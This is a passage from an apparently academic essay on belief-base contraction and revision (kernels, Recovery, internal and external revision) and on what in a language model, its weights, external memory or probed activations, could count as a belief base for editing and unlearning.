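The result {p} looks like an oversight. The believer has deleted p ∨ q from the base but still believes it, since it follows from p. Hansson also defined a variant, saturated kernel contraction, that puts back any deleted belief the result still implies. It turns {p} into {p, p ∨ q}, which is a remainder. But it leaves {p ∨ q} unchanged, so the two methods still differ.

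The result {p ∨ q} seems sensible if the believer cannot decide whether to blame p or p → q for the unwanted conclusion, and gives up both. The light in the window is still a reason to think that somebody is at home. A partial meet contraction that treats the two remainders as equally good would lose that belief too, and leave nothing. If the believer blames only p → q, removing p as well seems wasteful, because p does no harm once p → q has gone.

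Booth, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Link between Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction*, offer a more formal argument for kernels. They define a contraction whose result may be any set between the intersection of all the remainders and some single remainder. In the example, {p} and {p ∨ q} both lie between ∅ and {p, p ∨ q}. They prove that this method, although defined without kernels, allows exactly the same results as kernel contraction, and they take this agreement as support for kernel contraction. On belief sets, kernel and partial meet contraction coincide if one closes the result of the kernel contraction.

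### The postulates for bases

Hansson proved that an operation on a base is a partial meet contraction if and only if it satisfies four postulates:

- Success: if p is not a logical truth, then p ∉ Cn(B ÷ p). The result does not imply p.
- Inclusion: B ÷ p ⊆ B. Contraction adds nothing.
- Relevance: if r is in B but not in B ÷ p, then there is a set B′, with B ÷ p ⊆ B′ ⊆ B, such that B′ does not imply p but B′ ∪ {r} does. A sentence may go only if restoring it, perhaps together with other lost sentences, could make the difference between not implying p and implying it.
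- Uniformity: if exactly the same subsets of B imply p as imply q, then B ÷ p = B ÷ q.

Kernel contraction satisfies Success, Inclusion and Uniformity as well, but replaces Relevance with a weaker postulate:

- Core-retainment: if r is in B but not in B ÷ p, then there is a set B′ ⊆ B such that B′ does not imply p but B′ ∪ {r} does.

Core-retainment differs from relevance only in that B′ no longer has to contain everything that survived the contraction. For example, the contraction that leaves {p ∨ q} removes p. Core-retainment allows this because {p → q} does not imply q on its own but does once p is added. Relevance does not allow it, because B′ must then contain p ∨ q, and any such set that includes p → q already implies q without p.

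Both postulates prevent unnecessary removals. If B does not imply p, no subset of B does either, so no sentence meets the condition for removal and the base stays unchanged. Vacuity, which AGM lists as a separate postulate for contraction, therefore does not need to be assumed here.

Uniformity requires more than treating logically equivalent sentences alike. In base 1, c and h ∧ f each follow only from the whole base {h, f}, so giving up either sentence must have the same effect, even though the two are not equivalent. In base 2, the stored belief c implies c by itself but does not imply h ∧ f, so the two contractions may differ, and they do, because c remains after h ∧ f is given up.

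### Recovery

AGM's postulates for contracting a belief set include Recovery, K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, under which a believer who gives up p and then adds it back regains every earlier belief. Some cases support it. In *Criticism of the Model*, Fermé and Hansson (2018) describe someone who doesn't find their key in the usual pocket, stops believing that they have it with them, and finds it half a second later. This person seems to regain all their earlier beliefs.

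Every partial meet contraction of a belief set satisfies Recovery because the set is deductively closed. Let q be any belief in K. Since K is closed, it also contains p → q, which follows from q. Suppose some remainder of K by p did not contain p → q. Adding p → q to that remainder would make it imply p, so the remainder would already imply (p → q) → p. In classical logic that sentence implies p, but a remainder by p cannot imply p. Every remainder therefore contains p → q, so the contraction keeps it, and adding p again yields q.

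If a believer who holds the closure of base 1 gives up c by dropping f, the contracted belief set still contains c → f, "If Wyatt is Camila's child, then Xavier is his father". If the believer later reads on a school form that Wyatt is Camila's child, the belief that Xavier is his father returns, although the form does not mention a father. On the base, the same contraction turns {h, f} into {h}. Adding c gives {h, c}, which does not imply f, so Recovery fails. Recovery does not always fail on a base, since removing f from base 1 and adding it again restores the base exactly.

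Hansson's best-known counterexample to Recovery cannot be answered by calling the restored beliefs sensible guesses. That reply could work for f, because Xavier is Camila's husband. In the counterexample, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son (s) and a daughter (d). A friend then points out that the book is a novel, so the reader contracts by s ∨ d and no longer believes that she had a child at all. Later, a reliable source reports that she did have a child. The reader should now believe s ∨ d and nothing more specific. But the belief set still contains (s ∨ d) → s and (s ∨ d) → d, so adding s ∨ d restores both s and d. With the base {s, d}, the contraction removes both sentences, and the later report gives {s ∨ d}.

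Recovery has stranger results in other cases. Suppose the reader believed only that Cleopatra had a son, stopped believing that she had a child, and then learned that she had a daughter. The reader still believes that if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son. Since a daughter is a child, the reader concludes that she had a son. Fermé and Hansson report a result of Niederée's showing that this happens whenever both Recovery and Closure hold. They also describe someone who believes that a number is divisible by 6, gives up the belief that it is divisible by 2, and then learns that it is divisible by 8. Recovery restores the belief that it is divisible by 6, so the person concludes that it is divisible by 24.

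David Makinson, one of AGM's founders, replied that such examples add information that a belief set does not record. They assume that the reader believes there was a child only because they believe there was a son and a daughter. He found Recovery acceptable for a "naked" theory, which has no such structure of reasons. Hansson answered that actual beliefs always come with such a structure, so naked theories supply no examples for or against Recovery.

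In *Recovery recovered*, Glaister defended the postulate differently, arguing that the examples misdescribe what the reader gives up. On his view, the reader who learns that the book is a novel wants to stop believing s ∨ d, s ∨ ¬d and ¬s ∨ d. The last two are equivalent to the conditionals (s ∨ d) → s and (s ∨ d) → d, so giving them up prevents the beliefs in the son and the daughter from returning. This saves the postulate, but somebody must now work out which extra sentences to remove, whereas contracting the base by s ∨ d alone gives the right result.

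Recovery is also hard to replace while keeping belief sets. Core-retainment only forbids removing beliefs that play no part in implying p, yet on a belief set, given the other basic postulates, both it and Relevance are equivalent to Recovery. This is because a closed set contains so many conditionals that even a weak rule against needless loss protects the ones that restore the lost beliefs when p is added back. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco constructed an operation on belief sets that avoids Recovery, called severe withdrawal, but it has a serious defect. For any two beliefs that are not logical truths, either giving up the first removes the second or giving up the second removes the first. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, there is at least one of these beliefs that she cannot give up without losing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia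 of Philosophy still lists a plausible contraction of belief sets without Recovery as an open problem.

Recovery would be an awkward property for unlearning. If a developer removes c and f from a model but c → f remains, anyone who tells the model that Wyatt is Camila's child can get his father's name back.

### Removing first or adding first

On a base, one can combine expansion and contraction into revision in either order:

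- Internal revision removes, then adds: B ∗ p = (B ÷ ¬p) + p.
- External revision adds, then removes: B ∗ p = (B + p) ÷ ¬p.

Internal revision is the Levi identity without closure. Between its two steps, the believer has no view on whether p is true. In external revision, the believer briefly holds both p and its negation, then removes whatever implied the negation.

A belief set does not allow the second order, because adding p to a closed set that contains ¬p yields every sentence in the language. The base {h, f, ¬c} is also inconsistent, but it contains only three sentences.

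Suppose the believer with base 1 trusts the marriage more than the paternity and learns ¬c. Internal revision first removes f, leaving {h}, and then adds ¬c to give {h, ¬c}. External revision first adds ¬c, giving {h, f, ¬c}. The only kernel for c in this set is {h, f}, so external revision then removes f, the less trusted of the two, and also gives {h, ¬c}.

External revision never removes the new sentence p. If some set together with p implies ¬p, then the set implies ¬p without p, so p belongs to no kernel for ¬p and no incision can remove it. For the same reason, both orders offer the same range of results for any single revision. The orders differ in what information the believer has when choosing among those results.

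Suppose the believer with base 1 receives either the report ¬c or the report ¬c ∧ r, where r is "The hospital's records of fathers are full of mistakes". Internal revision contracts by c in the first case and by c ∨ ¬r in the second. Uniformity requires the same contraction in both cases, because the subsets of {h, f} that imply c are the same ones that imply c ∨ ¬r. If the believer gives up h after the first report, they must also give up h after the second, even though the second report gives a reason to give up f instead. In external revision, the believer adds the report to the base before deciding what to remove. The two bases then differ, so Uniformity does not apply, and the choice can depend on r.

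This is a good reason to prefer adding the correction first. A correction often indicates which old beliefs are unreliable, and internal revision doesn't use that information unless the preferences that guide the contraction also depend on the correction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that neither operation is a special case of the other.

### Can a selection function do the same work?

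Abe's belief base is {p, q} and Bob's is {p, p ↔ q}, where p means that the Liberal Party will support the proposal and q is a claim about Ms. Smith's vote. When they learned ¬p, Abe kept believing q, while Bob concluded ¬q. Neither had to choose which beliefs to keep, because each base has only one remainder by p, which is {q} for Abe and {p ↔ q} for Bob.

AGM's defenders attribute the difference to the men's selection functions, and this explanation works in this example. If p and q are the only basic sentences in the language, the shared belief set K has two remainders by p, Cn({q}) and Cn({p ↔ q}). If Abe's selection function picks the first and Bob's picks the second, AGM predicts exactly the same disagreement.

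To see how far the reply extends, one can compare what each framework allows at the level of closed sets. A contraction of a base B determines a contraction of its closure K. If B − p is the contracted base, then K ÷ p = Cn(B − p). Hansson calls such an operation base-generated, and characterised several kinds of it: see Hansson, in *Theory contraction and base contraction unified* (1993). One of these theorems concerns a consistent belief set K. Some finite base for K generates a given contraction of K, by way of partial meet contraction, if and only if the contraction satisfies eight postulates. Five are AGM's own: Closure, Success, Inclusion, Vacuity and Extensionality. The other three are:

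- Finitude: there is a finite set X such that every K ÷ p is the closure of some subset of X.
- Symmetry: if every possible result of contracting K implies either both p and q or neither, then K ÷ p = K ÷ q.
- Conservativity: if K ÷ p lacks something that K ÷ q contains, then there is some r such that K ÷ r includes K ÷ p and does not imply p, but K ÷ r and K ÷ q together do imply p. Like Relevance, this rules out losses without a reason.

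Recovery is not among the eight postulates, so the AGM reply fails for contraction. When the believer with base 1 gives up c by dropping f, the result is Cn({h}). No selection function on K can produce this result, because every remainder of K by c contains c → f, which Cn({h}) does not.

The reply works much better for revision. Gärdenfors's theorem requires a contraction to satisfy only the five AGM postulates on the list, so the Levi identity turns such a contraction into a revision that satisfies AGM's six. Every operation that satisfies those six is a partial meet revision of K, so for any internal revision of a consistent base, some selection function on the closed set leads to the same beliefs. In the family example, the belief set keeps the unwanted conditional c → f when the believer gives up c, but the next step adds ¬c, which implies c → f anyway. Both accounts therefore end with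 Cn({h, ¬c}).

An example from Rott's *Just Because* shows the same contrast. The bases {p, q} and {p ∧ q, p ∨ q} have the same closure. The first believer has separate reports that Xavier is at home (p) and that Camila is (q). The second has one report that both are at home, and has also seen the light in the window. If they give up p, the first still believes that Camila is at home, but the second believes only that somebody is. If they then learn ¬p, they have the same beliefs again, since p ∨ q and ¬p together imply q.

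Rott used these bases to test whether a ranking of beliefs can carry the information in a base. He ranked the beliefs in the closure by comparing the ways each base allows a believer to give them up. The two bases produced the same ranking. Anyone who had only the belief set and this ranking would therefore have to treat the two believers alike, and would get at least one of the contractions wrong. Rott argues that no ranking of this general kind can come closer to capturing the information in a base.

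### What the base adds

These results suggest that bases matter more for unlearning than for editing. For contraction, the counterpart of unlearning, a base allows results that AGM rules out. For a single revision of consistent beliefs, it adds no result that a suitable selection function could not supply. (Inconsistent beliefs are another matter, because only a base distinguishes one contradiction from another.)

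Even for revision, a base leaves the selection function fewer choices. In a language whose only basic sentences are h, f and c, the closure of base 1 has four remainders by f, which the selection function can combine into 15 different results. The base itself has one remainder and so one result. In an infinite language, the selection function may have to choose among infinitely many remainders of a belief set, none of which is the closure of a finite set. *Three Approaches to Finitude in Belief Change* (Hansson 2007) notes that the result may have no finite base even when the original belief set had one, so a computer could not store it as a list of sentences. Contracting a base with n sentences always produces one of its subsets, of which there are at most 2ⁿ.

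Bases also deal better with a series of changes. AGM's selection function applies to one belief set, and the original theory supplies no new function for the belief set that results from a contraction. Fermé and Hansson add that a fairly small rearrangement of the definition solves this for partial meet contraction. The problem is smaller for a base, because the contracted base still shows which beliefs are stored. If the believer gives up f and then h, Base 2 becomes {h, c} and then {c}, with no choice to make at either step. Hansson (1992), in *In defense of base contraction*, considered repeated change the most important advantage of bases. He later found kernel contraction better suited to repeated change than partial meet contraction.

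The main objection to using a base is that the result then depends on how the beliefs are written down. Replacing the stored sentences h and f with the single sentence h ∧ f doesn't change what follows from the base, but a believer who gives up f now loses h as well. Many logicians want the result to depend only on what the sentences mean. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon built this requirement into their postulates for revising a finite set of beliefs, which they also call revising a base. Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald (2021) warn in *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* that this use of the term differs from Hansson's. Under Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates, revising base 1 and base 2 by the same new fact would always have to give equivalent results.

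Rott defends the dependence on form. The elements of a base are the beliefs with independent standing. Someone who got h and f from a single document has one such belief, while someone who got them from two documents has two, so merging or splitting the sentences would misreport the believer's grounds. Deleting sentences that follow from others, as one might with a set of axioms, would also be a mistake, because it would turn base 2 into base 1.

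This defence assumes that there is a fact about which beliefs have independent standing. This holds for a database, because someone entered its sentences. If a researcher could not tell whether a language model had stored c or derived it, they could choose whichever base fitted the model's observed behaviour. The base would then be as much an outside assumption as AGM's selection function.

### The cost of finding every kernel

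Kernel contraction requires the believer to remove at least one sentence from every kernel, and even a small base can have a great many kernels. Suppose a base contains two sentences about each of ten guests, one that the guest arrived at a party by eight and one that the guest left it after midnight. Either sentence implies that the guest was there. Deriving that all ten were there takes one sentence about each guest, and each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to choose those sentences is a kernel. With thirty guests there are more than a billion kernels.

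The number of remainders can also be large. The party has only ten, since removing both sentences about one guest is enough. But a base with ten separate pairs of sentences, where each pair implies c as h and f do, has ten kernels and 1,024 remainders, because each remainder leaves out one of the two sentences in every pair.

Wu and colleagues tested unlearning on a modest set of invented data, with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 people, and 48 rules that connect the relationships. For each target fact, they looked for minimal sets of facts whose removal stops the target from following. A set is minimal if putting back any one of its facts would let the target follow again. What is left after removing such a set is a remainder. For more than half of the facts, a random search found between 6 and 17 such sets. To score an unlearning method, they needed the set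 that best matches what the method had removed. Finding it can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently, so they used the best match among the sets their search had found.

A single contraction does not require the complete list. We can go through the base from the most important sentence to the least, keeping each sentence unless it and those already kept would together imply p. This always produces a remainder and takes one implication test per sentence. The tests are quick for simple if-then rules like those of the family, but can be very slow in full propositional logic. The method also requires a strict ranking of the stored beliefs, and Almeida and Casals note that AGM theory gives little guidance on how to obtain such preferences from users, data or experts.

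## What in a language model would count as its belief base?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the elements of a belief base as beliefs that someone holds independently of any other belief. To apply this definition to a language model, one has to find things in or around the model that behave like stored beliefs and have clear enough boundaries to count.

Whether a belief is an element of the base depends on what would happen after a change, so the best evidence comes from changing the model. Questioning the unchanged model is not enough, because base 1 and base 2 give the same answers until f, the belief about Wyatt's father, is removed. Their answers then differ because base 2 also stores c, the belief that Wyatt is Camila's child.

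### Sentences in the training text

The training text is the easiest candidate to list because it already consists of sentences. A document that states c on its own, as a school form might, gives c the independent standing that Rott had in mind. Counting the beliefs in the text is harder, since Berglund and colleagues' 30 paraphrases of one invented fact presumably express only one belief.

A more serious problem with treating the training text as the belief base is that editing the model doesn't change the text, so no edit could revise the base. The text is better treated as evidence of where a belief came from.

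### Facts in the weights

For facts stored in the weights, an element of the belief base would be a place in the network that holds one fact. Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, calls a memory addressable if each fact has a site that can be edited on its own and that the network reads again whenever it needs the fact.

Niu trained small models from scratch on about 40,000 synthetic facts and gave some of them an extra memory of 128 sub-networks, called experts. In the design Niu examined most closely, a single expert carried 93–98% of the weight when the model looked up a fact. Switching off a different expert left recall intact. The model also used the same expert when the fact was the second step of a two-hop question. Such a fact behaves much like an element of a belief base, because it is stored in one place and other answers depend on it.

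The facts were still not cleanly separated. With 40,000 facts and 128 experts, each expert holds about 300 facts on average, and editing one fact could change 5–50% of the answers about other facts in the same expert. When Niu switched off the whole memory, the model still recalled a third of the facts, so the rest of the network held some of them too.

Most language models have no such added memory. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes edits to a type of model that does, in which particular word sequences trigger the memory entries. Disabling the entries for a revised fact usually stopped the model from recalling it, while disabling the same number of other entries did not. The method selects entries for the original wording of each fact and for four rewordings, so one fact may have several entries, and counting entries would then overstate the number of beliefs.

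### Entries in an external memory

Many AI assistants keep notes outside the model and read them when needed. As elements of a belief base, these notes are easy to separate and count, and deleting one really removes it, but some are not independent of the others.

*MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that stores "my important contacts are Ana, Ben, and Chloé". A language model worked this out from the user's calendar and the user's own definition of an important contact. The system stores this derived belief like any other. If the user deletes a meeting or changes the definition, the entry stays until something removes it.

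*MemDerive* (2026) found that memory systems updated 82.4% of the answers that a new record changed explicitly, but only 41.1% of those that changed because something they depended on had changed. It recommends recording what each stored value depends on. In belief revision terms, this would mark which entries are derived, and the remaining entries would be the base. Those entries would be only part of the whole assistant's base, because the model that reads the memory also has facts in its weights.

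### Answers given without reasoning

A researcher could also treat a model's immediate answers as stored beliefs and the answers that require written reasoning as derived ones. This needs no access to the weights, but it sorts beliefs by effort rather than by independence from other beliefs. Gemini 3 Pro immediately answered most of Greenblatt's two-hop questions, though it is unlikely to have stored the answers. Calderon and colleagues found that written reasoning often helps a model retrieve a fact it had already stored. The number of beliefs classed as stored would also depend on the prompt, since adding a list of irrelevant numbers raised Gemini's score.

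An answer might also fail to express a belief. People usually take an assertion to express one, which is why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd even though it could be true, a problem known as Moore's paradox. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on such sentences, and the models mostly recognised the absurdity. With reasoning switched on, they accepted the sentences 53 percentage points more often when the speaker was only reading a line from a worksheet aloud, while their acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by 6 points.

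Zheng and colleagues then asked each model what a speaker could say in various states of mind, and what state of mind a speaker must be in to say each thing. The two sets of answers did not match. They conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. The tests concerned a fictional speaker, so they don't show that the models' own answers fail to express beliefs. But if Zheng and colleagues are right, a model's skill at judging assertions is weak evidence that it believes what it asserts.

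### Statements that a probe reads as true

A probe is a small separate model that uses a language model's internal activations to predict something, such as whether the sentence the language model is processing is true. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using the activations of one middle layer of Llama-3-8B. This suggests that a model may give a wrong answer even when its earlier layers encode the right one.

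The result depends on the kind of probe. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared two probes that predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions. A probe that could combine information from many positions in the text was right 88% of the time, while a simpler linear probe on the same layer was right 32% of the time, barely better than chance. A researcher with only the linear probe might have concluded that the information was not there.

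Probes are also limited as a way to find a base because they classify any sentence that a researcher feeds to the model, so the number of "beliefs" depends on how many sentences the researcher tries. A good probe would accept c whether the model had stored it or derived it, and would also accept "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote Hamlet". It therefore samples something closer to a belief set than to a base.

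### When does an internal state count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for treating something inside a model as a belief. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model has no use for the winnings. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false. Each criterion is a matter of degree:

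- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about questions on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it is roughly consistent, does not change when someone rephrases a sentence, and also covers logical combinations of sentences.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its output, so that changing it changes the output in the way a changed belief would.

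No single criterion is enough to show that a model's internal state is a belief. One earlier probe was over 80% accurate on common facts, but its accuracy fell to 40–60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probe had picked up something that merely coincided with truth in the original data. Coherence is not enough either, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could also be coherent.

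In 2024 the evidence on uniformity was slightly unfavourable, because even positive and negative statements about cities seemed to need different probes. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, later tested all four criteria and found strong accuracy in large models, but only moderate coherence. Pushing the activations in the direction a probe had identified reliably changed the models' behaviour, which supports use. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects, which supports uniformity.

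Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model could have beliefs even though it is trained to predict the next word. They say that critics who deny this confuse what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth as a by-product. A model may likewise track truth because doing so improves its predictions.

The four criteria do not identify a belief base, because a derived belief can meet all of them. To tell derived beliefs from stored ones, a researcher would need to know how removing some beliefs changes the others. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave open what to require of a model's beliefs over time.

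Definitions of knowledge also differ in how much else must accompany a belief. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned five philosophical definitions into conditions for a language model to know something.

| Definition | A model knows p if … |
|---|---|
| True belief | p is true, and the model believes p, believes everything that follows from p, and believes nothing that implies ¬p |
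| Justified true belief | p is true, the model believes it, and there is a justification, such as sound written reasoning |
| Knowledge as a basic notion | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" |
| Intellectual virtue | p is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at truth |
| Prediction | p probably meets the first definition, but only for consequences relevant to the purpose |

The first definition builds in deductive closure, and the "knowledge bank" resembles a belief base. Llama-3-8B answered that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The first definition is so strict that the model does not count as knowing that platypuses are mammals, whereas it does under the last definition because the rule about eggs holds for most mammals.

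Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Most in both groups disagreed with the knowledge bank (84% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists). This is a weak objection to belief bases, because one can accept that a model stores beliefs and still deny that storing a sentence amounts to knowing it. When asked whether current models know anything, 11% of the philosophers and 34% of the computer scientists said yes.

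### The redundancy argument

Training text often states a consequence as well as the facts that imply it. An article that gives someone's city of birth may also name the country, and a model can learn the two statements separately. The model then resembles base 2 more than base 1, and retracting the statement about the city leaves the one about the country in place.

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, looked for such redundancy in 3,000 chains of two to four facts. In more than two thirds of the chains, the first and last names appeared together in at least one paragraph of Wikipedia. For example, Fanta's manufacturer has its headquarters in Atlanta, and the names "Fanta" and "Atlanta" appeared together 25,834 times. A paragraph can contain two names without stating how they are connected, so these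 counts show only how often a model could have learned the consequence directly.

Ju and colleagues then edited single facts in two older models, GPT-J and Llama-2 7B, and asked about the end of each chain in three wordings. For 15–24% of the chains, depending on the model and editing method, the model had accepted every edit but still gave the old final answer at least once. The names in chains where it repeated the old answer tended to appear together more often, as the redundancy argument predicts. But for 39–58% of the chains the model gave some other wrong answer at least once, and a stored consequence explains only the repeated old answers.

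Whether an old answer survives an edit can also depend on the model's architecture. In Niu's models without added memory, every edit to a single fact succeeded, but the matching two-hop answer changed accordingly in only 0–3% of cases, compared with 71–96% in models with the memory. The models without it may have memorised the two-hop answers during training, or they may have worked them out from a second copy of the fact that the edit did not reach. All the models learned from the same kind of data, so redundant text alone does not determine whether a model behaves like base 2.

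Xu and colleagues faced a similar problem with external memories. After a user redefined "important", one memory never detected the change and got 7.5% of its affected values right. Another detected nearly every change and used a language model to work out the new values, but got only 6.7% right. Failures of detection and repair thus produced similar scores, and Xu and colleagues separated them by varying each independently.

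A comparable experiment on a model's weights would vary whether the training text states the consequence:

1. Fine-tune a model on invented people and their cities of birth, such as "Wyatt was born in Lyon". For half of them, also state the country: "Wyatt was born in France".
2. Ask for each person's country before the edit.
3. Edit the city from Lyon to Turin, and keep only the cases where the model now names Turin.
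4. Ask for the country again, without written reasoning, and record whether the answer is France, Italy or something else.

The link between city and country should be a real fact, because the models in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* could combine an invented fact with a real one but could not combine two invented facts with each other. The possible explanations then predict different results.

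| Explanation | Text stated the country | Text never stated the country |
|---|---|---|
| The stored consequence gets in the way | France | France before the edit, Italy after |
| The model cannot infer the country | France | No reliable answer before or after |
| The model infers it from an unedited copy of the premise | France | France before and after |

All three explanations predict the same answer when the training text has stated the country. Tests that use well-known facts therefore can't easily distinguish between them, because the training text usually states the consequences of such facts somewhere.

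A further test is to delete the stored consequence along with the premise. If the stored consequence was the only obstacle, the model should now give the new answer. Ju and colleagues tried something close to this on chains whose names often appeared together, by switching off the neurons that seemed to carry the shortcut from the first name to the last. In Llama-2, the share of chains with an old answer fell by 7–10 percentage points, while the change in the share with a correct new answer ranged from a drop of 1 point to a rise of 3. The stored consequence was one obstacle, but removing it rarely left a model that could infer the new answer. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that some of the neurons may have carried patterns of wording rather than facts.

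Whether a leftover consequence is a mistake depends on the change. If the developer only retracts the city, the model may reasonably keep a country it learned separately, as with base 2. If the developer changes the city to Turin, the old country contradicts the new city, and a consistent revision has to remove it.

### Does a model have beliefs to edit?

Hase and colleagues raise several doubts that apply to any of these candidates. One is that a model trained on many people's writing may simulate agents without being one, in which case only the simulated speakers would have beliefs. It would then be unclear whose beliefs an edit should change, because an edit usually comes as a sentence with no context.

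There is some evidence that models represent the beliefs of different agents. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that probes on parts of Mistral-7B could predict, with over 75% accuracy, both what a story's protagonist believed and what was true from an all-knowing "oracle" perspective. But a model could represent others' beliefs and still have its own, as people do. Hase and colleagues themselves note that later training on human feedback rewards truthful and consistent answers, which may give a model its own point of view. Mendozza and Søgaard's results on uniformity also suggest this, though they concern consistency across subjects, and comparing different simulated speakers would be a stronger test.

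A model may instead be more like a database, which has no aim to be truthful or consistent. Any contradictions in it would be the fault of the people who built it. This is a reason not to expect a model to repair itself, but a belief base can still describe the model. The theory applies to databases as well as to people, and a developer can require that an edit succeed and leave the database consistent without assuming that the database has either aim.

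Hase and colleagues also point out that a model can express uncertainty in two ways. It can give "Paris" a probability of 80%, or it can give a probability near 100% to "Paris, I am 80% sure". An edit might change one without changing the other. A belief base avoids part of this problem because each sentence is either in it or not. But contraction still depends on which beliefs the believer would give up first, and the two kinds of confidence could lead to different orders.

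The last doubt is whether fine-tuning makes a model revise its beliefs. During training, a model learns from a fixed body of text and a fixed set of human ratings. It doesn't learn from either how to revise its beliefs when new information arrives, so a few training steps on a new sentence may not trigger any process of revision. Hase and colleagues' experiment, in which edits carried over poorly to related facts, is consistent with this doubt. But they also cite evidence that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones during fine-tuning, which may be a rudimentary form of rational revision.

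The theory of belief bases suggests another reply, that derived beliefs need no revision process of their own because they change when the stored beliefs do. Niu's models with an added memory worked roughly this way. After an edit to one fact, most two-hop answers changed to match because the model read the new fact when answering. Consequences that are themselves stored are harder to revise. If a model has separately learned that Wyatt was born in France, something has to find and remove that belief when his city of birth changes to Turin, and training on the new city alone includes no instruction to do that.

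## What should count as following from the base when the reasoner is limited?

A believer with a belief base stores only some sentences, but the theory usually applies classical Cn to them. Remainders, kernels and Success all depend on what a set implies, however many steps the derivation takes. A believer with base 1, {h, f}, therefore counts as believing that Wyatt is Camila's child (c), even if they have never thought of it.

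Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) point out in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* that nothing physical could see all the consequences of its information. The obvious remedy is to replace Cn with a weaker operator. Cn is used both to describe what the believer believes and to test whether a contraction has worked. Weakening it usually makes the description more accurate, but it can also make the test too easy to pass.

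### Explicit and implicit belief

In 1984 Hector Levesque proposed a logic with two kinds of belief. Implicit belief is closed under classical consequence, while explicit belief follows a much weaker logic in which a sentence and its negation can both be true. *On AGM for Non-Classical Logics* (Wassermann 2010) describes a series of logics by Schaerf and Cadoli that range from one to the other. Each logic has a set S of basic sentences that must be either true or false but not both. Any other basic sentence may be both. An empty S gives Levesque's explicit belief, and an S that contains every basic sentence gives classical logic.

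We can write the family rule in the base as ¬h ∨ ¬f ∨ c. If S is empty, c does not follow, because h and ¬h can both be true, so the whole base can be true while c is false. Adding only h to S is not enough, because f and ¬f can still both be true. Once S contains both h and f, c follows. Each sentence added to S can double the time needed to test whether something follows.

When S is empty, the believer does not believe c, so contracting by c removes nothing. The success postulate holds under the weak logic, although the base still implies c classically. Wassermann points out more generally that the meaning of a postulate changes with the logic behind it.

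Levesque's explicit beliefs still include some idle consequences, such as "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote Hamlet". Later logics define explicit belief as membership in the belief base. In *Multi-Agent Belief Base Revision*, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2021) count a sentence as an implicit belief if it is true in every state that makes the whole base true. If the family rule holds in all states, a believer with base 1 explicitly believes h and f and implicitly believes c. Explicit and implicit belief thus match stored and derived belief, but implicit beliefs are still closed under classical logic. Checking what an agent believes in this logic is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and no known method is fast in every case.

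*A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents* (Gutsche, 2026) instead gives each agent its own consequence operator, which may miss valid inferences or draw invalid ones. For example, someone pays €10 a month for a subscription that halves all prices, spends €100 a year on purchases, and believes that the subscription saves money. They have never worked out that it costs €120 a year and saves €100. Whether a believer with base 1 believes c then depends on whether their operator includes the family rule.

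This could describe a language model that never reverses a certain relation. But Gutsche requires every operator to satisfy Inclusion, Monotony and Iteration, so an agent that can draw an inference once can always draw it again from the result. A reasoner that runs out of steps does not meet this condition. Gutsche also leaves the revision of such agents' beliefs to future work.

### Attention and single steps of inference

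Wassermann (1998), in *Resource Bounded Belief Revision*, notes that AGM assumes a perfect reasoner with infinite memory. Her alternative separates what a believer has stored from what they are thinking about. In the 1999 article *Resource bounded belief revision*, a belief state has a set of explicit beliefs and a set of active sentences. About six basic operations move sentences into, out of and between these sets, or apply a single step of inference. Larger changes are sequences of these operations, and AGM is a limiting case.

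On this account, a believer who has stored h and f does not yet believe c. They must first think of both sentences together, infer c, and store it. Similarly, language models combine facts more reliably when the prompt contains them than when the models have to recall them.

The theory does little to determine which changes are rational, because chains of its basic operations can lead from any belief state to any other. A believer also needs a policy for what to think about and when to stop. Wassermann's 2000 thesis provides part of such a policy, an efficient method for focusing on the relevant part of a belief state.

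### Reasoners that apply fixed rules

In *Resource-bounded belief revision and contraction*, Alechina, Jago and Logan describe a simpler agent. Its memory contains only basic sentences and their negations, and its program contains rules such as "from h and f, infer c". It applies a rule when all the rule's premises are in memory. For each belief, it records how it derived the belief and what it has derived from it. An observation counts as a derivation without premises.

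To contract by a belief, the agent takes three steps:

1. It cancels every derivation that used the belief as a premise.
2. For each derivation of the belief itself, it contracts by the weakest premise.
3. It deletes the belief.

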